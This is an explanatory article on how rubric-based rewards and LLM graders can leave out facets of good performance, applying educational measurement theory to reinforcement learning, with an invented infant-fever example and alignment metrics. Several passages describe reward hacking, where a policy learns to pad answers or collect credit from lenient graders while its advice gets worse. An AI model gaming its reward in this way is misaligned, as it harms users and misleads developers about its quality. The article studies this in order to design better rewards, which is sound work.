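# Construct underrepresentation in rubric-based reward models and LLM grading

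## What a rubric reward measures and what it can leave out

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and medical schools use them to mark clinical examinations, because a written list makes markers more consistent and shows candidates what counted. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have adopted rubrics too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces their use from educational measurement to the grading of model answers, and then to training. In training, the rubric score serves as a reward, and the procedure changes the model so that it produces high-scoring kinds of answers more often.

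People want a model that gives sound medical advice, and a checklist about fever stands in for that goal. Testers call the quality that a score should represent the construct, and they call its distinguishable parts facets. Accuracy and relevance, for example, are facets of good medical advice. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure is too narrow and leaves out important facets. It makes an examination grade misleading. The damage can spread further in training, because the model drifts towards whatever the checklist credits and the reward does nothing to preserve what the checklist omits.

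### From prompt to reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning starts with a prompt, such as a patient's question, and a rubric of weighted criteria for that prompt. The model in training, known as the policy, writes an answer. A second language model, the grader, reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria and returns a verdict on each criterion, normally 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains a model to use search tools and write long answers with citations, also allows 0.5. An aggregation rule combines the verdicts into one number.

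HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces three of its criteria for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer gets 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for advice to text less and call more. It loses 5 if it does not recommend professional help for worsening headaches, tingling or weakness. The two positive criteria are presence-based, which means an answer meets them by including something. An answer can avoid the penalty only by adding another sentence, because the fault is an omission. The penalty therefore works like a presence-based criterion, although it looks like an absence-based one, which an answer meets by avoiding a fault.

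Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for a rubric with positive and negative weights as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the grader's verdict on it. An answer earns the weight of every good property it has and of every fault it avoids, and the division keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the three neck-pain criteria were the whole rubric. An answer with good posture advice, nothing about texting and no warning signs would get 9/20, or 0.45. With one more sentence on warning signs it would get 14/20, or 0.70.

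HealthBench itself divides by the positive points alone. The same two answers then score 4/15 and 9/15, and a bad enough answer scores below zero unless the scorer clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, as the pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) does. For any one rubric, the two conventions express the same quantity on different scales, so they rank answers identically until clipping applies. With clipping, further faults in an answer already at zero no longer lower its score.

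The last step is the training update. Many projects use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in which the policy writes several answers to one prompt and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers that score above the group's mean more likely and answers that score below it less likely. *OR Else* (2026) explains that this comparison within the group replaces the separate value model that older methods had to train.

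Because of that division, a small weight limits a criterion's influence less than it seems to. If fifteen answers score 0.50 and a sixteenth scores 0.60 because it adds a disclaimer, the sixteenth has an advantage of nearly four. If the disclaimer criterion's weight is cut to a tenth of its original value, the advantage is still nearly four, since the standard deviation shrinks along with the lead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same effect for right-or-wrong rewards, where advantages grow on questions that nearly all the answers get right or nearly all get wrong. A trivial criterion can therefore steer training on any prompt where the answers tie on everything else.

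### Where the method came from

Developers used written criteria to train language models before anyone called them rubric rewards. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) trace the practice from Constitutional AI in 2022, which used a fixed set of principles to guide AI feedback, to Rule Based Rewards in 2024, which turned natural-language rules into direct rewards for safe behaviour. Both applied general rules across many prompts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own rubric and trained on the resulting scores.

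Gunjal and colleagues wanted to extend a method that already worked in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer and assign the reward. Medicine has few such checks. They treat a checkable answer as a rubric with one criterion of weight 1, which a longer rubric generalises. They assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many science prompts, and had two OpenAI models write rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote sixteen answers to each prompt for GPT-4o-mini to grade. In the best variant, the grader saw the rubric but gave one overall rating instead of a weighted sum of scores for each criterion. This variant beat a model trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings by up to 31 per cent, in relative terms, on HealthBench, and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice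 science test.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' sample rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. It has two "essential" criteria (the right formula and a safe dose of about 150 milliequivalents), three "important" ones, one "optional" one and one "pitfall", a frequent error to avoid. Their weighted-sum variant gives these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. They phrase pitfalls positively, so avoiding the error adds credit. The weights of the seven criteria total 5.3. An answer that recommends 300 milliequivalents, twice the safe dose, but gets everything else right would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

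Gunjal and colleagues give four pieces of design advice:

- ground the rubric in expert knowledge, or in a good reference answer;
- cover several dimensions of quality, including common errors;
- weight the criteria by importance, so that factual correctness outweighs style;
- write each criterion so that a grader can check it alone.

Experiments by Gunjal and colleagues support some of this better than the rest. On a HealthBench subset, policies trained on full rubrics scored 37.2 per cent and those trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9, which favours breadth. Training with model-written rubrics led to a score of 35.9 per cent when the model had a reference answer and 32.0 when it did not. But dropping the importance labels raised the score to 38.8, and dropping the pitfalls did not change it. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models struggle to write useful pitfalls because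 doing so requires a sense of how answers usually go wrong. The differences are small, and the scores themselves came from rubrics. If the HealthBench rubrics also omit some aspect of good advice, these scores would not show its loss.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Validity concerns whether a score means what its users take it to mean. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that early testers treated validity as a correlation, so that a test was valid for whatever it predicted. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) set out the broader view that is now standard. In this view, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score, rather than a property of the test itself.

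*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) uses a blood test to illustrate that a test's validity depends on its use. The prostate-specific antigen test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because antigen levels are often high in healthy men, and the test leads to needless biopsies and finds cancers whose treatment often doesn't help the patient. It remains useful for following patients after diagnosis and treatment.

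A rubric that ranks ten finished models sensibly may still fail as a reward, because a policy in training changes in response to its score. Cook and Hatala write that validity evidence, strictly speaking, applies only to the purpose, context and group of learners for which it was collected. After 400 training steps, a policy is in effect a different group of learners from the one the rubric's writers saw.

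Messick names two major threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when an assessment is too narrow. For example, a driving test that consisted only of written questions would leave out steering, braking and looking in the mirror. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores differ because of something other than the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with needlessly difficult reading passages, which lowers the scores of poor readers who know the subject. Irrelevant features can also raise scores, as when some candidates already know the text in a reading test.

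Answers graded by language models have many features that are irrelevant to what the grade is meant to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only the surface form of answers. These matched 67.4 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known collection of chatbot comparisons. Irrelevant features are therefore a concern with human voters as much as with model graders, since length, layout and tone can predict many preferences.

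Messick holds that construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance both operate in every assessment, and a single gap in a rubric can cause both. If a rubric omits relevance and its other criteria check only whether something is present, the score underrepresents the construct because relevance has no effect on it. The score also starts to track length, because every added paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion and no criterion penalizes padding. Someone who notices only the effect of length may add a length penalty, which would discourage rambling but also the long answers that complicated cases require.

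Which threat is present depends on what the score should mean. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is an irrelevant influence on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what a test should measure when the construct is the broader one he calls mathematical power. Similarly, a gentle tone towards a worried parent is irrelevant when the construct is medical knowledge but part of the construct when it is good advice.

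To organise the evidence, Messick distinguishes six aspects of validity. The right-hand column carries each one over to rubric rewards.

| Aspect | In testing | For a rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the important parts of the domain, and only those? | Does every facet of a good answer have criteria? |
| Substantive | Do candidates really use the mental processes that the tasks should call for? | Does the policy work through the case, or produce phrases that graders credit? |
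| Structural | Does the scoring rule match the way the parts of the construct fit together? | Should extra tips make up for a dangerous error? |
| Generalisability | Do scores hold across other tasks, occasions, groups and markers? | Would other prompts or another grader give the same result? |
| External | Do scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts? | Do rubric scores rise and fall with doctors' overall judgments? |
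| Consequential | What follows from using the scores, intended or not? | What does the policy become after training on them? |

The list shows where to look but not what to check first. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, supplies an order by treating the use of a score as a chain of inferences. In Cook and Hatala's account, the chain has four links: scoring leads from an observed performance to a score, generalisation from that score to performance across the whole test domain, extrapolation from there to performance in real life, and the last link from there to a decision. Each link rests on assumptions that may be false, and the tester's job is to find the shakiest assumptions and test them first. *The interpretation-use argument* stresses that Kane offered the four links as examples, so a different use may need a different chain.

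With a medical rubric reward, a grader scores each answer. The developer takes the scores on some thousands of prompts as a measure of skill with medical questions in general, takes that skill as evidence of usefulness to real patients, and releases the model on that basis. The first step, the scoring inference, assumes that the score captures the key aspects of the answer. If the rubric omits one, this step can fail even if every verdict is correct. The scores are also used for a second kind of decision, which examinations lack. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm acts on each batch of scores at once and makes some answers more likely, usually long before a person has read them.

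### An invented example: the baby with a fever

The following case and its numbers are invented. A parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a fever and asks what to do. A panel of paediatricians has agreed on what makes a good answer and how much weight each facet gets. The triage decision (how urgently a doctor must see the baby) has a weight of 0.35, accuracy 0.25, relevance 0.15, clarity 0.10 and home-care information 0.15.

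Someone else wrote the rubric, which has ten criteria of equal weight. Six concern home care: fluids, clothing, room temperature, rest, how to take a temperature and how often. Two concern triage: the advice that a doctor should see the baby today and the danger signs that call for an ambulance. One checks a fact, the temperature that counts as a fever. One requires a disclaimer that the answer does not replace professional advice. No criterion covers relevance or clarity.

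Answer A is short and sound. It tells the parent to have the baby seen today, names the danger signs, gives the right threshold and mentions fluids and clothing. It omits the other four home-care items and the disclaimer. Answer B is long. It covers home care completely and includes the disclaimer, but it leaves out how urgent the matter is and gives the wrong threshold. Most of its other statements are true, so the panel would give it 0.6 for accuracy. It would also give it 0.4 for relevance and 0.2 for clarity.

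| Facet | Target weight | A, share achieved | B, share achieved | Criteria in rubric | A meets | B meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage decision | 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance | 0.15 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | – | – |
| Clarity | 0.10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | – | – |
| Home-care information | 0.15 | 2/6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Disclaimer | 0 | – | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
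| **Result** | **1.00** | **0.90** | **0.38** | **10** | **5** | **7** |

The target value of each answer is the sum of weight times share:

- Answer A: 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 + (0.15 × 2/6) = 0.90
- Answer B: 0 + (0.25 × 0.6) + (0.15 × 0.4) + (0.10 × 0.2) + 0.15 = 0.38

The rubric score is the number of criteria met, divided by ten:

- Answer A: (2 + 1 + 2 + 0) / 10 = 0.50
- Answer B: (0 + 0 + 6 + 1) / 10 = 0.70

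If GRPO trains on both answers as a group of two, the mean reward is 0.60. A is 0.10 below the mean and B is 0.10 above it, so the update makes answers like B more likely. If the rewards were the target values instead, the mean would be 0.64 and the update would favour A. When this happens over many prompts, the reward rises while the advice gets worse, which developers call reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues found that it also happens outside invented examples. In practice, developers train on a rubric because nobody can read the target value off an answer.

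### Three faults that look alike in the score

A poor answer can score 0.70 for three reasons: the grader misapplied a criterion, a facet has the wrong weight, or a facet has no criterion at all. The total does not show which of these happened, and fixing one can leave the others in place. This division combines two schemes. Mahmoud and colleagues separate grader error from limits in the rubric's design. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric failures into nine kinds, and lists missing criteria and badly set weights separately.

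All twenty of the grader's verdicts in the fever example were correct, so a better grader would have returned the same 0.50 and 0.70. A lenient grader might wrongly accept Answer B's disclaimer, which refers to professional advice, as telling the parent to have the baby seen today, and Answer B's score would rise to 0.80. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this vacuous credit, which an answer receives for a requirement it has not carried out. When this recurs, GRPO can reinforce general remarks in place of the specific action the criterion demanded.

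The weights, however, are badly wrong. Home care holds 0.60 of the rubric but deserves 0.15, while triage holds 0.20 but deserves 0.35. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) illustrates this problem with a question about the capital of France, where under equal weights a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores the correct "Paris". Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on the less essential criteria. However, their judges were five expert profiles played by a language model, so the count depends on what that model considers essential.

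Correcting the weights puts the two answers in the right order. With the disclaimer criterion removed and triage, accuracy and home care weighted in their target proportions of 0.35 to 0.25 to 0.15, Answer A scores 0.65/0.75, or 0.87, and Answer B scores 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. Someone who tested the rubric only on these two answers would conclude that it was fixed.

The corrected rubric is still incomplete because it has no criteria for relevance or clarity. If Answer A's advice were buried in a thousand muddled words about the history of thermometers, and its relevance and clarity fell to zero, the target value would drop from 0.90 to 0.65, but the rubric score would stay at 0.87. No choice of weights can separate the two versions because they meet exactly the same criteria, and a perfect grader can't either because every verdict is already right. Separating them requires a new criterion, which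 somebody can write only after noticing that relevance and clarity belong to the construct.

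## Defining good performance before writing criteria

The paediatricians in the fever example agreed on what makes a good answer, but someone else wrote the rubric and didn't have to match it to their agreement. Real projects can skip the agreement altogether. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, had models write criteria directly from reference answers. When the criteria are written first, a missing facet is hard to spot because there is no definition of good performance to compare them with. Testers therefore decide what they want to measure before they write any items.

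For a test of job skills, test developers usually start with a job analysis, which uses observation, training manuals and surveys of workers and supervisors to study what people in the job do. A task analysis then breaks one piece of work into steps. For a question about a feverish baby, the steps might be to establish the baby's age and temperature, check for danger signs, decide how soon a doctor must see the baby and explain that decision. A domain theory explains which abilities produce good performance and how they combine. Messick considers such work, in which researchers break a task into the processes it requires and assemble these into a model, fundamental to validation. In the fever case, the theory would include the fact that very young babies can have a serious infection with few outward signs, so age alone can determine how soon a doctor must see the baby. Developers put the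 results into a test blueprint, a table that shows each content area's share of the test.

*A Brief Introduction to Evidence-Centered Design* (Mislevy, Almond and Lukas, 2004) treats an assessment as an argument from evidence. The designer states a claim about the candidate, works out what behaviour would support it, and devises tasks that could bring out that behaviour. *Implications of Evidence Centered Design for Educational Testing* (2006) divides the work into five layers. The first two are domain analysis (gathering knowledge about the subject) and domain modelling (organising that knowledge into claims and evidence). Item writing comes well after both.

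Suppose a designer wants to test whether a policy can judge how urgent a fever is. If every prompt concerns a baby who needs to see a doctor that day, a policy that always recommends seeing a doctor that day will score well even if it can't judge urgency. The designer also needs prompts about older children with mild fevers who can stay at home. No extra criterion could make up for leaving those prompts out.

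### The Navy radioman test

In the 1980s the US armed services built hands-on tests of military jobs, partly to find out whether their entrance examination predicted job performance. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes how the Navy chose tasks for its radiomen. Project staff compiled a list of 124 tasks from training documents, two earlier job analyses, supervisors' judgment and their own observation. Sixteen experts sorted the tasks into piles of similar content, and a statistical analysis of the piles produced four groups. The Navy then surveyed 1,042 radiomen and experts about which tasks were important, frequent, complicated or often done wrong, and 53 per cent returned usable answers. It selected 15 tasks based on these ratings and on the time and equipment available.

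The last column below shows how 15 places would divide if each group's share matched its number of tasks.

| Content group | Tasks in the job | Places out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and processing messages | 69 | 8 |
| Setting up equipment | 23 | 3 |
| Maintaining equipment | 21 | 3 |
| Handling secure messages | 11 | 1 |

Counting tasks is not enough to set the weights, however. If one mishandled secure message can do more harm than fifty slow ones, that group deserves more than one place. The fever rubric made this mistake by giving home care six criteria because it is easy to divide into items.

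The services also excluded some tasks for practical reasons before selection began. They dropped live-fire tasks because of danger or cost, although the Marine Corps kept one. For some jet engine work, where a mistake could be expensive, the Navy and Air Force had mechanics explain aloud what they would do. Some cuts do little harm, since a mechanic who can wire down one screw correctly need not do it thirty times. But the National Research Council also considers a more serious omission, a grenade-launcher test that covers everything except whether the soldier can hit the target. It asks testers who make such cuts to document them and to warn the people who use the scores.

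The experts' choices also skewed the sample toward commonly performed tasks. The Council compared 22 tasks the experts had selected with the full list of 124. On average, 60 per cent of radiomen had performed a selected task, compared with 36 per cent for a task on the full list. The selected tasks were rated only slightly more important, with a mean of 3.54 against 3.42. The Council suspects that people mistake what comes easily to mind for what is representative. A rubric writer who begins with fluids and rest may be making the same mistake.

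The Council preferred to draw tasks at random within each content group, because expert panels disagreed about which tasks mattered and a random sample supports conclusions about the whole job. Most of the services kept using experts to select tasks, partly for fear that officials would reject a test that did not look like the job. The services could also fit only 15 to 30 tasks into six to eight hours of testing. A policy can answer thousands of prompts, so developers have less reason to hand-pick them, although experts still have limited time to write rubrics.

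### Why a rubric cannot define its own construct

Messick treats a score as one of many possible indicators of a construct, not as its definition. On this view, a rubric does not settle what "good advice" means. If the fever rubric defined good advice, Answer B would be the better answer by definition, and nobody could object that relevance was missing, because good advice would mean only what the rubric scores.

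For some work, the criteria can cover the whole construct. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, gives the example of a technical assignment judged only on whether the solution works, how efficiently it runs and how well it copes with difficult cases. Programming problems with automatic checks are close to this. Criteria don't fully cover the constructs for essays, designs and clinical consultations, and someone has to decide what those constructs include.

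Messick's example of communication in mathematics shows how people decide what good performance includes. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics made communication part of "mathematical power" in its 1989 standards. No analysis of test scores could have shown that it belonged there. Mathematicians must convince others that a result is right, which is a reason to include it, but candidates who write poorly would then lose marks for mathematics they can do. In Messick's account, the answer depends on how compelling the evidence and arguments are. A developer could likewise argue that good medical advice includes a calm tone because frightened parents take in calm instructions better, and could test whether they do. A developer who simply leaves tone out of the rubric has also decided the question, but without giving a reason.

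### Criteria that emerge during judging

Even a careful panel may not be able to list every criterion in advance. Sadler describes university teachers who grade against a fixed list and then meet a piece of work whose quality depends on something the list omits. Sometimes they cannot name it, and sometimes it is a specific criterion, crucial to the judgment, that nobody thought to include. Publishing the list amounts to promising that nothing else will count, so teachers cannot use the new criterion openly. They commonly adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches the grade they believe in.

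Sadler's explanation is that any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. Published essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection drawn from such lists had more than 50 and could have grown further. He proposes that a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or construct outstanding work that falls short on some of the criteria, or work that does well on all of them without being of high quality. The fever rubric fails this test because Answer A is good but meets only half the criteria.

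Sadler relies on conversations with academics and does not estimate how often these things happen. In *What We Really Value*, Broad (2003) studied one first-year writing programme in detail, at an American university he calls City University, where teachers met to pass or fail students' work without a rubric. He went through about 700 pages of transcripts and documents and marked every passage that gave a reason for passing or failing a text (described in the method chapter, *Studying Rubric-Free Assessment at City University*). He found 124 reasons and merged those that overlapped into 89 criteria. Of these, 46 concerned the text itself, 22 its context and 21 other matters. For comparison, he quotes a well-known scoring guide that has five criteria for its top grade.

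Broad's 89 criteria include significance, organisation and spelling, but also attendance and what would benefit the student. Asking what graders value therefore also turns up things they perhaps ought to ignore. In Broad's procedure, dynamic criteria mapping, teachers discuss sample papers, including some likely to divide them, while scribes record every reason they give. The group sorts these reasons into clusters, working up from the actual remarks, and then debates which criteria it should keep. Broad warns against adopting another programme's map of criteria, because each map reflects particular teachers and texts.

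Broad's material also contains an argument for written criteria. Half the instructors failed a sample essay called "Gramma Sally", mainly for faults in mechanics, control and consistency, although it achieved several of the things the programme valued most. Without agreed criteria, whether such an essay passes depends on who reads it. Sadler acknowledges that universities adopted explicit criteria to make grading less arbitrary and to show students the grounds for their grades. *The complexity of grading student work* (2023) concludes that teachers need to identify and communicate their tacit criteria to reduce variation in grades. Broad accepts that a rubric raises agreement by narrowing what markers may consider.

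Agreement between markers is a good reason to write criteria down, but it doesn't show that the criteria cover everything that matters. If every marker ignores relevance, for example, their scores can agree even though none of them assessed it. A rubric reward needs written criteria anyway, because a grader must apply them to thousands of answers during training, but there is less need to keep those criteria fixed. Teachers owe students advance notice of the criteria, while developers have no such duty to the policy and can add a criterion that emerges from reading answers, as long as they don't treat scores from before and after the change as comparable.

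### Getting criteria out of experts

HealthBench (Arora et al., OpenAI, 2025) had 262 physicians write criteria directly, with a separate rubric for each conversation. It also identifies 34 especially important aspects of model behaviour on which physicians agreed. A rubric for a single conversation can name the exact warning signs that matter for neck pain, which a general rubric could not. But the writer has to decide which facets to cover each time, and one physician may overlook what another would include.

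Experts who cannot list their criteria may still apply them when they mark up a draft. In *Instructions for Classroom Dynamic Criteria Mapping* (2005), Broad has students gather their teacher's written comments and work out what the teacher values from both the praise and the complaints. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a language model, which reads reviewers' comments on passages in past drafts and proposes a rubric. The model then uses the rubric to predict the comment on a given passage, and a second model scores from 0 to 10 how well the prediction matches the actual comment. Where predictions fail, the method adds missing criteria, splits broad ones and merges duplicates. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the rubric that predicts best on a separate set of drafts.

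Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 with no rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the refined one. For research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine, with new items on organisation, clear wording and whether a literature review compares its sources. On six tasks that already had a reference rubric, refinement raised coverage of that rubric by 1.17 points out of 10 but lowered precision (freedom from excessive or inappropriate criteria) by 0.19.

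Most of the improvement in prediction came from tasks where a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, so there was a set list of criteria to recover. With real reviewers' comments the gains were smaller, from 3.00 to 3.42 on research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 on essays. The gain on proposals is within the variation between runs. A rubric built from comments may also omit skills that every draft already shows. If every draft gets the urgency right, for example, reviewers may never mention it, and the policy can then lose that skill in training without any fall in its reward.

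### How the question limits the criteria

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, trace some weak criteria to the wording of the question, because broad questions allow too many good answers to list and so push rubric writers towards vagueness. They prefer criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading, such as "the response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". A criterion that asks only for a scientifically accurate explanation leaves the grader to decide what is accurate. Grader models agreed more on the explicit criteria, with an average kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.72 against 0.61 for the vaguer ones, although the comparison included only 59 vaguer criteria.

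Narrowing a question can also make it useless for training. One user asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A simple rewrite asked for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and all four sampled answers failed all six criteria. Such a tie gives GRPO no training signal. For their own version, Zhang and colleagues extracted key points from strong models' answers and built a scenario around them, in which a sports doctor reviews a powerlifter with a level of 1,450 nanograms per decilitre. Ten of the 13 criteria for this version separated the four answers. On the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, a policy trained on questions rewritten this way scored 76.5, compared with 68.6 after rubric training on the original questions and 71.0 for the starting model.

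The powerlifter question is easier to grade, but it is a different question that tests diagnostic reasoning. The original user probably wanted to know about his own health, and answering him well would mean working out what he was asking and explaining why normal ranges vary. Across the training data, the share of criteria that check reasoning rose from 5.9 to 24.6 per cent, while the share that check specific facts fell from 66.6 to 37.7. Zhang and colleagues also kept only questions on which the starting policy's pass rate was between 20 and 50 per cent, which removed those it already answered well or could barely answer.

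The ArenaHard result makes broad damage unlikely, but it does not test how the policy handles vague health questions. A developer whose users ask such questions should reserve a share of the blueprint for them in their original wording. The added noise looks tolerable, since graders disagreed on 17.6 per cent of verdicts for the most open quarter of questions, compared with 12.1 per cent for the most closed quarter.

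### A one-page statement of the construct

A developer can record these decisions on one page before anyone writes a criterion. The following statement extends the invented fever example to young children in general, using the panel's weights.

The construct is the quality of one written answer to a parent who asks about a young child's fever. The score will serve as a training reward. The prompts are parents' real messages, unedited and sampled at random within groups defined by the child's age and the correct level of urgency. Each facet has a fixed weight, no matter how many criteria share it.

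| Facet | Weight | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Triage decision | 0.35 | States how soon a doctor must see the child, if at all, and names the danger signs that call for an ambulance |
| Accuracy | 0.25 | Makes no false medical statement |
| Relevance | 0.15 | Keeps to what this parent needs to know about this child |
| Clarity | 0.10 | Puts the decision where a frightened parent will find it, in plain, calm words |
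| Home-care information | 0.15 | Covers fluids, clothing, room temperature, rest, and how and when to take a temperature |

Length, headings and disclaimers are not part of the construct and don't count toward the score. The next table lists parts of good advice that the score leaves out.

| Known exclusion | Reason | Limit on the score's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the parent follow-up questions | Each prompt allows only one answer | No evidence of skill in taking a history |
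| Judging a rash from a photograph | The prompts contain only text | No evidence about advice based on images |
| Answering in languages other than English | The panel reads only English | No evidence about other languages |
| Whether the parent understands and acts | This would need a study with real parents | No evidence of better outcomes for children |

Each of these four needs a separate check before release.

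## Checking whether the criteria cover the definition

A developer who has written down the construct can compare the rubric with it. School testers call this an alignment study. Reviewers judge whether each criterion belongs to the construct and whether each facet has enough criteria, and a rubric can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, nine of the ten criteria in the fever rubric concern something the paediatricians wanted, but none covers the facets of relevance and clarity.

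### Rating the criteria that exist

In 1975 the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple vote. Each member of an expert panel rates an item as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The university guide *Calculating CVR* gives the formula for the content validity ratio of an item:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of panel members who call the item essential and $N$ is the number who rated it. The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. Suppose ten paediatricians vote on the ten fever criteria, with these invented results:

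| Criterion | "Essential" votes out of 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| See a doctor today | 10 | 1.0 |
| Danger signs | 10 | 1.0 |
| Temperature that counts as a fever | 9 | 0.8 |
| Fluids | 7 | 0.4 |
| Clothing, rest, how to take a temperature, how often (each) | 4 | −0.2 |
| Room temperature | 2 | −0.6 |
| Disclaimer | 1 | −0.8 |

Small panels can produce high ratios by chance. If ten raters voted by coin toss, seven or more would call an item essential about 17 per cent of the time, so the vote for fluids is weak evidence. Nine or more would do so about 1 per cent of the time. With a panel of five, only a unanimous vote would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

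The mean ratio for the whole rubric is 0.10. Keeping only the criteria with positive ratios leaves four, with a mean of 0.80. Deleting the fluids criterion as well raises the mean to 0.93 but leaves home care with no criterion. Relevance and clarity don't affect any of these figures because nobody voted on them. The teaching site Statistics By Jim notes that the ratio separates necessary questions from unnecessary ones but does not identify missing facets. Representativeness, or how well the criteria as a set reflect the whole construct, needs its own measure.

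### Comparing the rubric with the blueprint

Norman Webb, an education researcher, developed a procedure for checking school examinations against curriculum standards. The National Academies' *Keeping Score* (1999) recommends his categories to reformers who want balanced assessments, and warns against confining a test to whatever is easy to assess. The fever rubric has that fault, with its six home-care criteria. Webb's later studies use four criteria:

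- **Categorical concurrence.** As Webb, in *Webb Alignment Criteria*, defines it, the same or consistent content categories must appear in both documents. The fever rubric fails, because relevance and clarity appear only in the panel's definition.
- **Depth-of-knowledge consistency.** The items should demand as much thought as the standards do. The panel wants an answer with no false medical statement, but an answer can meet the rubric's only accuracy criterion by repeating one number.
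- **Range-of-knowledge correspondence.** The items should touch enough of the separate points within each category. The accuracy criterion covers one fact out of the dozens that an answer could get wrong.
- **Balance of representation.** The items should not crowd onto a few of those points. The two triage criteria pass, since one concerns how soon a doctor must see the baby and the other concerns the danger signs.

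Deciding how much alignment is enough is still a matter of judgment. In a later paper, *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments*, Webb describes the acceptable levels as pragmatic decisions and lists unresolved issues about them.

Webb's criteria produce several verdicts. Andrew Porter's alignment index produces one number, which makes it easier to compare drafts of a rubric. Testers first express the blueprint and the test as shares of a common set of categories. In the Surveys of Enacted Curriculum, which NCME's *Content Alignment in Standards based Educational Assessment Slides* (2025) teaches alongside Webb's method, the categories combine topics with expectations of performance. The index is

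$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |x_i - y_i|$$

where $x_i$ is the target share of category $i$ and $y_i$ is its share of the test. A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure from information theory, compares both sets of shares with their average, $m_i = (x_i + y_i)/2$:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i \log_2\frac{x_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i y_i \log_2\frac{y_i}{m_i}$$

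A category with a share of zero adds nothing to its own sum. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 to 1, so subtracting it from 1 gives a score with the same range as Porter's. The fever example needs a sixth category for the disclaimer, with a target share of 0.

| Category | Target share | Rubric share | Difference | Part of the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage decision | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
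| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Clarity | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Home-care information | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.104 |
| Disclaimer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.10** | **0.318** |

Porter's index is 1 − 1.10/2 = 0.45, which means that 45 per cent of the rubric's weight matches the allocation the panel would have chosen. One minus the divergence is about 0.68 for the same rubric. This figure is higher because it uses a different scale, so the two measures should not be compared with each other.

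The two measures also weight shortfalls differently. Triage and relevance each fall short by 0.15, and both shortfalls lower Porter's index by the same amount. In the divergence, the relevance shortfall counts five times as much as the triage one because relevance has no criterion. The divergence is therefore the more sensitive measure of construct underrepresentation, but it makes the triage shortfall look trivial, even though bad triage advice could kill the baby.

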